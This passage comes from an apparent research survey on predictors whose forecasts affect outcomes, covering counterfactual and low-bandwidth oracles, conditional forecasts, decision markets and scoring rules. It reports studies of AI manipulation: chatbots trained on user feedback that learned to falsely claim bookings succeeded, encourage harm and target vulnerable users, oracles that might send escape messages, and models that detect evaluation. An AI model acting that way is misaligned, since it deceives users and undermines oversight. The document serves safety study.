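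Ordinary training on recorded outcomes uses only the first part, because the program receives each outcome as a 1 or a 0 and treats it as a constant. Programmers can get the same result inside a larger calculation with a stop-gradient, a command that passes a number on while ignoring how it depends on earlier steps. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training with a stop-gradient converges to a nearby fixed point if the response at that point is weak enough and each adjustment is small enough.

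Reinforcement learning can bring the second part back without anyone writing down the response function, because it reinforces whichever outputs earned higher rewards. Suppose the hospital gives similar patients different forecasts and grades each forecast against that patient's own recovery. Forecasts of 90% would earn a slightly higher average score than forecasts of 80%, so training would drift toward 90%, although nobody had specified how morale affects recovery. The drift would be slow, because individual scores vary so much that the hospital would need roughly 17,000 patients per forecast before the gap reached two standard errors.

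The same problem arises if a network learns to estimate the score of every possible forecast and then reports the forecast with the highest estimate. A developer therefore can't conclude that a predictor is safe just because its reward is a proper scoring rule, since the same rule leads to a forecast of 80% under one training method and 90% under another.

The Alignment Forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that oracles that use stop-gradients may still optimize outcomes to find a fixed point, which could have bad consequences.

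### Selecting models by their later scores

Developers often train many models and keep the best, which adds an outer loop of optimization. Krueger and colleagues studied whether this loop could restore an incentive that the inner training had left out. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would tend to acquire that behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, as it is for a predictor that learns from recorded outcomes while people react to its forecasts.

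It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an incentive is hidden from a learner or the learner is too weak to follow it. The researchers therefore built two environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and loses points for squared error. Without manipulation, the best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

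In the other environment, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so always defecting earns −0.5 per round and always cooperating earns 0. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, that is a sign that it has learned to follow the longer-term incentive.

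The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Without the outer loop, the basic learners almost never picked up the hidden incentive in either environment. With it, large populations often did, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed.

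The effect appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so the delayed benefits captured by comparing them over many steps don't fully explain it. Krueger's group suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and receives the benefit just as the comparison is made. To test this, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move. In three of five runs, a learner set to value only immediate reward kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, so this setting does not guarantee that a system will ignore the future.

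Context swapping, the proposed remedy, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits whichever learner comes next. This reduced cooperation, the unwanted behavior here, nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20%.

Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In the simulation, showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Over 20 matched trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. It caused more change only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and caused less change than ordinary training in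 less accurate ones.

The experiments used very small learners in environments that the researchers had designed to contain the incentive. They show that selection can reveal an incentive, but they didn't measure how often it does so in large models. A forecasting company could accidentally set up a similar outer loop by giving each version of its model to different customers and keeping the version with the best record. This would favor versions that made their customers more predictable. LawZero's proposed training process is meant to rule out this kind of selection.

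### Influence-seeking without a gradient

Hudson lists four routes by which a predictor could come to seek influence over outcomes even though no gradient runs through its effect on them. One is selection, which includes economic competition as well as population-based training. Developers may also build a network to compare candidate forecasts by their expected score before giving one, or training may produce an inner optimizer that does this. Finally, developers might create powerful models without using gradients at all, so the protection that gradients offer would not apply.

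Generalization is the remaining way a predictor could acquire the incentive, which limits how much training on past cases can reassure a developer. On old records, a predictor that reports the true probability and one that reports whatever will score best give identical forecasts, so training can't distinguish them. They diverge only after deployment, if the second one takes into account how people will now react to its forecasts.

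Abram Demski had raised such worries in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine that makes self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) offered money for a good explanation of what would go wrong with such a machine. Maxwell argued that the machine's model of the world might include an object called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but would treat it like any other object. Maxwell also argued that the machine would not have its answer while still working it out, so it could not plan around that answer's effects.

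Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training favors simple models. He argued that a network that needs to represent itself could store its prediction process twice, once as the machinery that makes forecasts and once as a description of that machinery, but that using one copy for both is simpler. A network that does this effectively identifies itself with the forecaster it is describing. Maxwell countered that a network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people aren't born knowing neuroscience. Neither had an experiment to settle this. Even if Hubinger is right, a predictor that understands its own influence could use that knowledge to find an accurate fixed point, without favoring the future that would give it the best score.

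Lukas Finnveden's objection applies even to a machine without self-awareness. If a machine's predictions affect the future during training, and it happens to learn a way to find fixed points (predictions that come true once they are made), training will favor that method. Finnveden agreed that this was unlikely for a machine that trained only on data it couldn't affect and then stopped learning, which fits the mathematics of retraining.

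Demski added the case of a person who often does whatever the machine predicts. The first predictions make this person's behavior slightly more regular, the machine learns these patterns, and its next predictions reinforce them, especially the ones that work well as suggestions. Together the person and the machine carry out a kind of optimization toward a fixed point, though neither is trying to reach one. The bank-run table shows a similar process with a newspaper's readers instead of one person.

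### Language models that learn to forecast

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning, the family of methods that can pass on the incentive to manipulate outcomes, to train language models to forecast real events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting questions and 2,000 resolved ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. When a question has already resolved, the model's answer can't affect its score by changing the event.

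The main danger with resolved questions is that the outcome leaks into the forecast, rather than that the forecast affects the outcome. The analysis in *AlphaBet* assumes that the model sees only the information about the outcome that was available on the forecast date. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that the model's pretraining data may already contain the answers. A model that remembers an answer will look like a better forecaster than it is, but it has no incentive to influence events.

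*FutureWorld* trains a model on events that are still unfolding, so the forecasts it makes during training could affect those events, but only if someone reads them and acts on them. The model can also search for evidence, and training can reinforce its search queries, but these only retrieve information. If the model could post messages or place trades, it would have another way to affect the events.

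The training method offers some protection too. *FutureWorld* uses GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. All the answers are scored against the same outcome. If a published forecast made that outcome more predictable, the scores of similar answers would rise together, so training would not reinforce one of them over the others for it. The hospital that gives each patient a different forecast lacks this protection because each forecast has its own outcome.

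The choice of reward could matter if such a model gained influence. The 8-billion-parameter model earned a Brier score plus a full point for naming the correct answer, because the Brier score alone gave it little reason to guess on hard questions. The combined reward performed best, and the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of cases. But the expected bonus equals the probability that the named answer turns out to be true, so if the model could raise that probability, the bonus would directly reward it for doing so.

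Some of these models drift toward forecasts of 0% or 100% when trained too long. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this problem alongside improvements of 5 to 10% in the Brier score. A forecaster that was manipulating outcomes might also give extreme forecasts, as in the patient example with a sensitivity of 0.3, but manipulation can't be the cause when the questions are already resolved. The paper treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training earlier.

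None of this shows how the models would behave if people relied on their forecasts. If a model's answers could never affect the outcomes used to score it, the model could not have learned manipulation from the reward, but it also hasn't been tested on whether it would refrain when it had the chance.

### Training on users' reactions

The incentive to manipulate is much harder to avoid when the score comes from a person who has just read the output. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, identified those rated especially well or badly, trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated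 the process with the new version. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

In one setting, the chatbot's tool for booking flights and similar services failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it had failed. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence among users who wanted approval for them. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and many more went ahead. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

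These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. A short horizon can hide an incentive whose benefits arrive later, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the benefit came right after the answer. The training method tried different responses at random and reinforced the ones that got good ratings, without access to a formula for how users would react.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice and left only 2% who would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize that 2% from clues in their backgrounds and behaved well with almost everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions of these users didn't say they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model, presumably because the tests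 rarely contained those clues.

Adding safety data did not remove the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, although the chatbot did better on safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

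The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. That looks like deliberate manipulation, but the researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Whether or not the chatbot planned to influence users, its training had clearly rewarded it for doing so.

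Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and the researchers consider some of their own settings unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of vulnerable users is enough to produce the pattern, which they also found in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

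A predictor that explains its forecasts could acquire an incentive to mislead its readers, even if it learned its probabilities from resolved questions. If developers later trained it on how convincing readers found its explanations, its score would depend on how those explanations affected readers' beliefs, and a misleading explanation could earn a better rating than an accurate one.

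## Asking about worlds the answer cannot affect

The question "Will this bank suffer a run?" is incomplete if readers react to the forecast, because the answer depends on which forecast they read. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an Alignment Forum post, raises the same problem for a highly trusted oracle whose stock market forecasts can move prices. Developers can complete the question by asking what would happen if nobody read the predictor's answer, or if people read some particular answer. Either way, the predictor's choice of answer has no effect on the event in the question.

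### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for a worst case in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence, would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and can send at least one message that would lead to its release.

Each question is a separate episode. The oracle commits to an answer, and a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event, E, and no human ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and grades it with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

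R = I_E · S(p, i)

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S(p, i) is the score for report p when outcome i occurs. The expected reward is

P(E) · S(p, q_E)

where q_E is the probability of the outcome given E. The oracle can't change P(E), because the draw ignores its answer. It can't change q_E either, because nobody reads the answer when E happens. It can change only p, and a strictly proper rule gives the highest expected score to p = q_E. A message that persuaded people to free the oracle would earn nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

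Suppose that 30% of similar banks suffer a run when the newspaper publishes no forecast, and that E has a 1% chance of occurring. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.58, or 0.0058. Forecasting a certain run, which scores best when readers see every forecast, has an expected reward of −0.004, so the oracle reports 30%. When E does not occur, the newspaper prints this figure, which lowers the chance of a run to 24.6%, as it did for the model trained on old cases. The oracle changes the outcome without having an incentive to do so, and its published forecast is more than five percentage points too high.

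More training would not make the published predictions accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero if nobody saw the prediction. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erasure events, in which nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero on those events but not on published predictions. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw the prediction earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would come true, and training on erasure events does not teach the network to make it.

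This kind of error is welcome in a warning, because the prediction turns out wrong when people act to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies. No published forecast can be correct in Hudson's intensive care unit example, but a counterfactual oracle would still have a definite answer, which is the 90% risk of death when doctors see no forecast. Reporting that risk would trigger the extra care.

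### The cost of hiding answers

If the probability of erasure, E, is 1%, the oracle gets a score for about one question in every hundred. A hospital that asked about 100,000 patients would give it about 1,000 scored forecasts to learn from. The hospital could raise E, but it would then withhold more forecasts from the people who needed them.

A later online post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine-learning terms. Developers keep training the predictor after deployment, picking the training cases at random from live questions. It credits much the same idea to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who explained it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Random selection has a statistical advantage over training on old records because the graded questions come from the same mix as the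 questions people rely on. Armstrong and O'Rourke also get more data from each erasure event by allowing several questions under it and adding up the scores.

The erased cases also have to happen to real people. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if the hospital gives the treatment after an erasure and records the result. In the intensive care unit, an erasure can leave a patient with a 90% risk of death without the care that the forecast would have triggered.

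The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing forecasts by letting erasure events happen only inside the system's model of the world. The operators always receive the answer, and the system calculates what would have happened if they had not. But without real erasures, the operators have no unread cases to check the model against.

### When other answers get through

Erasing one oracle's answer may not stop people from seeing another's. Suppose the newspaper responds to an erased forecast by asking a second oracle and printing its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle's forecast may account for it. The second oracle would report 30%, and printing that would lower the chance of a run to 24.6%, so the first would report 24.6%. Each additional backup oracle would have the same effect as another round of retraining, and with enough of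 them the first would report about 10%.

Rival newspapers can cause the same problem without breaking any rules. If two papers run separate oracles, each with its own 1% chance of having its forecast erased, both forecasts are erased on only one question in 10,000. In nearly all of its erasures, then, each oracle learns from an outcome that the other may have influenced. A comment in the 2019-era discussion of counterfactual oracles raised this problem, which would be easy to dismiss if oracles were rare. But *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) argues that the first oracle is unlikely to remain the only one, since building it would be evidence that others could be built.

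According to the comment, such oracles could learn manipulative predictions from one another unless their owners agreed to share a single random draw, but it describes the mechanism only vaguely.

A single oracle can also interfere with itself over time. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast about a bank on Monday, then erases and grades a forecast about the same bank on Tuesday. An oracle that cared about Tuesday's score could use Monday's answer to make Tuesday's outcome more predictable. The design therefore needs an oracle that values only the current episode, and training may not produce one. In the discussion below *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, one commenter imagined an algorithm that scrambles the network after each failure and leaves it alone after each success. The networks that last longest are those whose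 behavior leads to success in future episodes. The commenter later agreed that gradient descent does not work this way, but thought that evolutionary methods might. This fits what Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training.

Slow events are especially difficult. To grade a forecast of a recession within ten years, the operators would have to hide that forecast for ten years, while the oracle's published forecasts about banks, prices and jobs would still affect the economy. To see what happens without the oracle's influence, they would have to publish nothing for a decade, and they would get only one graded period.

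The argument also assumes that E is independent of the answer. Suppose editors hold back alarming forecasts, so that any forecast above 50% has a 10% chance of erasure instead of 1%. A report of 51% then has an expected reward of 0.049, more than eight times that of an honest report of 30%. E must be independent of the event too. If most erasures come from computer failures, and computer failures frighten depositors, the oracle will forecast the chance of a run during a computer failure.

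The oracle also must not be able to foresee the draw. Its reward is zero for every answer that people read, so if it could recognize those cases, it could give any answer without losing reward. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. If the draw is random and happens after the oracle has answered, the oracle cannot detect the result in time to adjust its answer.

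Finally, the automated grader has to be secure. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that the grader is a physical system that a capable oracle might find a way to influence. According to one reply, training would therefore have to produce an oracle that ignores any influence it has over the recorded outcome, "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

### Choosing from a short list

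Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what an answer can contain. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a fixed list that its operators consider safe, at the extreme just "yes" and "no". An answer picked from a list of 32 carries five bits of information, enough to state a probability to within about two percentage points but not to explain it. The answers are meant to be too short to persuade anyone to release the oracle. The operators have to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep the answers shorter than that.

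The list L might contain companies, and the oracle's task might be to pick the one whose stock will do best next week. Its reward could be (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen stock's rank, which gives 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst. Operators can also base the reward on their own judgment. To find a promising research project, they could fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice turned out.

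Because people read these answers, the incentive to influence outcomes remains. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose answers don't depend on people hearing them, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The bank run question is not top answer preserving. If the oracle stays silent, the best answer is "no", which is right 70% of the time. But if readers treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as 0%, "yes" comes true 94.6% of the time and "no" only 91.9%. The oracle therefore does better by answering "yes" and causing the run, even though its answer is only one bit.

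Several short answers can also combine into a long message. Two oracles that each give a five-bit answer can together send 1,024 different messages. Checking each oracle's 32 possible answers doesn't show that every combination is safe, because each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow operators to split a question between oracles only if they can verify the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the second. A single oracle that tried to maximize its total reward over many questions could also spread a dangerous message across its answers.

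### Asking about each possible forecast

The newspaper still lacks a forecast that is accurate once people read it. To get one, its staff could ask the predictor how likely a run would be if the paper printed 10%, then how likely if it printed 20%, and so on. Each question has its own answer and specifies the printed figure, so the predictor doesn't choose that figure. LawZero plans to train the Scientist AI on questions like these. Fornasiere and colleagues describe asking for the probability of an event "if you were to output q", for different values of q.

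The design treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, an action that sets a quantity from outside. Normally, a printed forecast of 90% is evidence that a bank is in trouble, since newspapers rarely print such figures about healthy banks. If the question simply stipulates that the paper prints 90%, the predictor learns nothing new about the bank's accounts and has to work out only what readers will do next. Bengio and colleagues accordingly require that an intervention change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Their consistency condition for a released forecast is

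q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where the right-hand side is the predictor's probability for event y, given the context x and the release of q. Any number that satisfies the condition is a fixed point, provided the predictor's estimates are right.

If the predictor knows the bank-run function exactly, the solutions are the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. In practice it would have to estimate the function, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. The newspaper prints only one figure about each bank, so nobody sees what would have happened if it had printed a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. However, small errors in the estimated function can lead to larger errors in the solution. If the predictor overestimates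 the chance of a run by one percentage point at every printed figure, the solution near 90% moves up by about two and a half points.

### Choosing between honest forecasts

When several numbers satisfy the condition, as 10% and 90% do for the bank, accuracy can't be used to choose between them, so the scaffold has to pick one some other way. That pick, even if made by coin toss, largely determines whether the bank suffers a run. Choosing a number is therefore an action, even when developers move the choice out of the predictor and into a line of code.

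Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, and they allow it to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. Under that rule, the newspaper would print 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If this means the least certain forecast, the newspaper would print 60%, and the bank would face a 60% chance of a run when another honest forecast would have reduced it to 10%.

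A scaffold that prints 10% because bank runs are harmful is choosing an output for its effects, so it is a simple agent by the definition used here. Its advantage over a predictor that made the same choice internally is that people can read the rule and object to it. But someone has to be responsible for the rule. The newspaper, the bank's regulator and an investor betting against the bank might each write a different one, and all of them would publish accurate forecasts.

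An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much control this choice can give. A number moves up or down by one at each step. For any released forecast between 25% and 75%, the chance of moving up equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct. If the scaffold always releases 75%, the number rises by an average of 50 over a hundred steps. If it releases 75% whenever the number is below a target and 25% whenever it is above, the number moves toward the target and stays close to it. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

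Sometimes no number satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues then allow the scaffold to release a number that roughly minimizes the gap between the forecast and the probability it leads to. In the intensive care unit, the scaffold would release 70% under this rule, the same deadly forecast that the quadratic score favors. Its gap is 20 points, whereas any forecast that triggers the extra care leaves a gap of more than 50. A rule that put survival first would instead release one of those less accurate forecasts. Withholding the forecast is no safer if doctors give the extra care only when a forecast triggers it. The paper's safety analysis assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and leaves cases where it isn't for separate analysis.

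### Forecasts that depend on what people do

The intensive care unit has a correct pair of conditional forecasts of mortality, 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, even though no single forecast is correct. Both stay true whatever the doctors read. Boeken and colleagues showed that this approach succeeds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and no hidden factor affects both. For the pneumonia patient, the condition could be whether the patient takes the tablets, as long as a gloomy forecast does harm only by making the patient stop. If the forecast also lowers morale, and morale affects recovery directly, it can still change the probability it describes.

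Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse that applies when a designer knows which variables affect which, but not how. If the forecast can affect the outcome by a path that doesn't go through the condition, at least one mechanism consistent with what the designer knows has no correct forecast. Other mechanisms may have one or several, as the bank does.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, it may not earn the best score. A forecaster might falsely predict a traffic jam on Route A, where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take the more predictable Route B. Nobody then finds out that the forecast for Route A was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee correct reports if the forecast can influence the condition at all.

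They offer two solutions. The first applies when a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast. The forecaster then receives

U + Δ · S′

where U is the decision-maker's actual benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, and S′ is a strictly proper score, on the same scale, for the forecast about the chosen action. Δ is a positive number smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. In the intensive care unit, let survival count as 1 and death as 0. Extra care has an expected benefit of 0.8 and its absence 0.1, so Δ could be 0.6. A forecaster that misled the doctors into withholding care would lose 0.7 in expected benefit and could gain at most 0.6 in accuracy. Among the forecasts that lead to extra care, the honest 20% has the best expected score.

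This solution rewards the forecaster for keeping patients alive. That may be reasonable for a human consultant, but it gives an AI predictor the stake in outcomes that separating prediction from action was meant to remove. The proof covers only influence through the doctors' decision, so it doesn't rule out the predictor raising U in other ways, such as tampering with the survival records. The forecast for the rejected action is also never checked, so a forecaster that predicted 100% mortality without extra care would receive the same reward. Finally, the designer must already know something about how much the actions differ in order to set Δ.

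The other solution is the variance correction described earlier, applied separately under each condition. If n patients receive the same forecast f and the same treatment, and a share r of them recover, the penalty is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The second term subtracts an estimate of the error that chance alone would produce. If 78 of 100 patients recover, the penalty is about −0.001 for a forecast of 80% and about 0.013 for a forecast of 90%. The forecaster gains nothing by keeping patients alive, but the method now needs at least two cases under every condition that occurs.

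Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify the assumption that the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. Their theory also covers only discrete conditions, such as extra care or none, not a continuously varying dose.

Where the assumption does hold, conditional forecasts make retraining much simpler. If every condition keeps occurring regardless of the forecast, one round of retraining on enough data produces a correct forecast, and later rounds don't change it. The intensive care unit's predictor would stop alternating between 90% and 20%. But the hospital would have to keep leaving some high-risk patients without extra care, as it would with erasure events.

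## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

Conditional forecasts give the risk under each option, such as the intensive care unit's 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. If these forecasts affect the patient only through the doctors' choice, they cannot change the actual risk under either option. But the predictor still influences which option the doctors choose, and the hospital can grade only the forecast for that option.

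### The forecast nobody checks

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments for a very ill patient. Treatment 1 gives a 50% chance of recovery and treatment 2 gives 25%. The predictor knows this, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both figures honestly, the doctor chooses treatment 1 and the predictor's expected score is log 0.5, or −0.693. If it instead reports a 20% chance of recovery with treatment 1, the doctor chooses treatment 2, and the expected score is

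0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562

The lie improves the predictor's score and halves the patient's chance of recovery. Nobody discovers it, because nobody sees what treatment 1 would have done. Hudson takes the example and its probabilities from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

The predictor gains by understating the chance of recovery under the better treatment, not by overstating it under the worse one. To get treatment 2 chosen by overstatement, it would have to claim a chance of recovery above 50%, and the hospital would then grade that claim. A claim of 51% has an expected score of −0.703, slightly below the score for honest forecasts.

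In the 2025 AAAI version of the paper, Hudson applies the same reasoning to intensive care. The predictor does best by reporting the true 90% risk of death without extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it. The doctors then withhold the care, which raises the predictor's expected score from −0.500 to −0.325. An auditor would find that 90% of the patients with a graded forecast of 90% had died, as predicted. By contrast, Oesterheld and colleagues found that when a predictor issues a single public forecast, the best-scoring report is usually somewhat inaccurate, so an auditor with enough data could notice.

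### Why a neutral scoring rule fails

Othman and Sandholm studied a decision-maker who always takes the action with the most attractive forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, logarithmic or otherwise, can guarantee that a lone expert does best by revealing the best action and its true probabilities.

A symmetric scoring rule, such as the quadratic or logarithmic rule, treats all outcomes alike, so it scores a 25% forecast of recovery the same way as a 25% forecast of death. Under such a rule, honest forecasts score worst at 50%, so the predictor prefers treatment 2 to treatment 1 whether the doctor wants the patient to live or die.

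A designer could avoid this problem by using a rule that gives higher scores for recoveries. That is easy enough with two outcomes, but a government choosing an economic policy would have to put a value on every combination of prices, jobs and public health that might result. Hudson wants to keep the rule symmetric because specifying what people value is a well-known difficulty in making AI safe.

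### Decision markets

Economists encountered this problem before AI researchers did. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on what would happen under each possible action. The decision-maker reads the market's forecasts, picks an action, and cancels all bets about the other actions.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a project manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. The market pays each expert the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast before it. Under the quadratic rule, correcting A's figure would earn this expert 0.02 on average if the manager hired A, and nothing if the manager hired B. So the expert corrects A's figure and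 also lowers B's below 70%, which leads the manager to hire A, the worse developer.

The expert gains from this lie by steering the manager toward whichever developer the market has misjudged most. The expert gains nothing extra from a developer being easy to predict, because the market subtracts the previous score.

### Choosing at random

Chen's group solve this by having the manager choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance, and by dividing each score by that chance:

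S = s(p_a, o) / d_a

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper rule, p_a is the forecast for the action taken, o is the outcome and d_a is the probability with which the manager took that action. If an action had a 1% chance of being taken, its score is multiplied by 100. On average, the larger weight offsets the smaller chance that the forecast is scored, so the expert's expected payment is the same as if someone had tried every action and scored every forecast. For the two treatments, the expected total is −1.255 if the expert is honest and −1.479 if the expert lies about treatment 1, however likely the doctor is to choose either treatment.

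Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken, because an expert loses nothing by making a false forecast about an action that has no chance.

The drawback is that people must sometimes take an action they believe is worse. If the intensive care unit withheld extra care from a random 1% of 10,000 high-risk patients, about 70 more of them would die. Making the worse action rarer requires larger payments. A manager with a budget of $50,000, in a market whose largest unweighted payment is $1,000, has to give each developer at least a 2% chance of being chosen. An AI developer can award points without spending money, but rare scores with very large weights are a noisy training signal, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data.

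The decision-maker also has to follow through on the random draw. Chen's group concede that it is "simply not credible" for a manager to hire a slower developer because of a random draw. Suppose hospital staff would overrule any draw that landed on a treatment they believed to be lethal. That treatment then has no chance of being used, so the predictor can misdescribe it freely. Worse, the predictor could make a good treatment sound lethal, and the lie would never be tested because the staff would refuse to use the treatment.

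Chen's group left open the more practical problem of how to run such a market through ordinary trading instead of asking experts for complete probability distributions. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version with tradable securities. It has the same expected payoff as the scoring-rule version, but the payoffs that traders actually receive may be spread differently.

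### Paying for good outcomes

The decision-maker could instead ask for a recommendation and follow it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen et al., 2014) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a single expert can have an incentive to recommend the action the decision-maker most prefers. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) identifies the payments that create this incentive when the decision-maker wants to maximize expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The payments must essentially give the expert a share in the decision-maker's success.

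Suppose recovery is worth 1 and death 0, and the hospital sells the predictor shares that each pay 1 if the patient recovers. The price starts at zero and rises steadily as the predictor buys, reaching 0.5 at half a share. If the predictor recommends treatment 1, a share is worth 0.5 to it, so it buys half a share for 0.125 and expects a profit of 0.125. If it recommends treatment 2, it stops at a quarter of a share and expects a profit of only 0.031. It therefore recommends treatment 1, and the hospital can infer the 50% chance of recovery from the size of the purchase.

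Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme that never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward one expert's honesty about the best action and its expected utility, but not about the rest of the forecast. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast would earn 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so an expert paid for accuracy would recommend the bad action. Boeken and colleagues could add an accuracy bonus to their scheme only because they assumed a known minimum gap between the benefits of any two actions.

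With only two outcomes, no information is lost, because the expected utility determines the probability of each. With more outcomes, a government might learn that a policy is the best on average without learning how likely it is to end in disaster. One of the paper's examples suggests a way around this, using two experts. The first recommends an action and receives a share of the benefit. The second forecasts the outcome of the recommended action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The second expert has no reason to lie, because they have no influence over the choice.

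However, the first expert now has a stake in what happens, as in Boeken's scheme. Someone also has to state the utility. The operators could avoid writing down their values in advance by rating each outcome after it occurs, but Hudson points out that this can fail if the outcome changes what they value or their ability to report it. A system rewarded according to these ratings could benefit from outcomes that make the raters more generous.

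Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, in general none of them can be allowed to profit when the project fails. This rules out skeptics who bet against a bad plan, even though they are among the more useful participants in an ordinary market.

### Scoring predictors against each other

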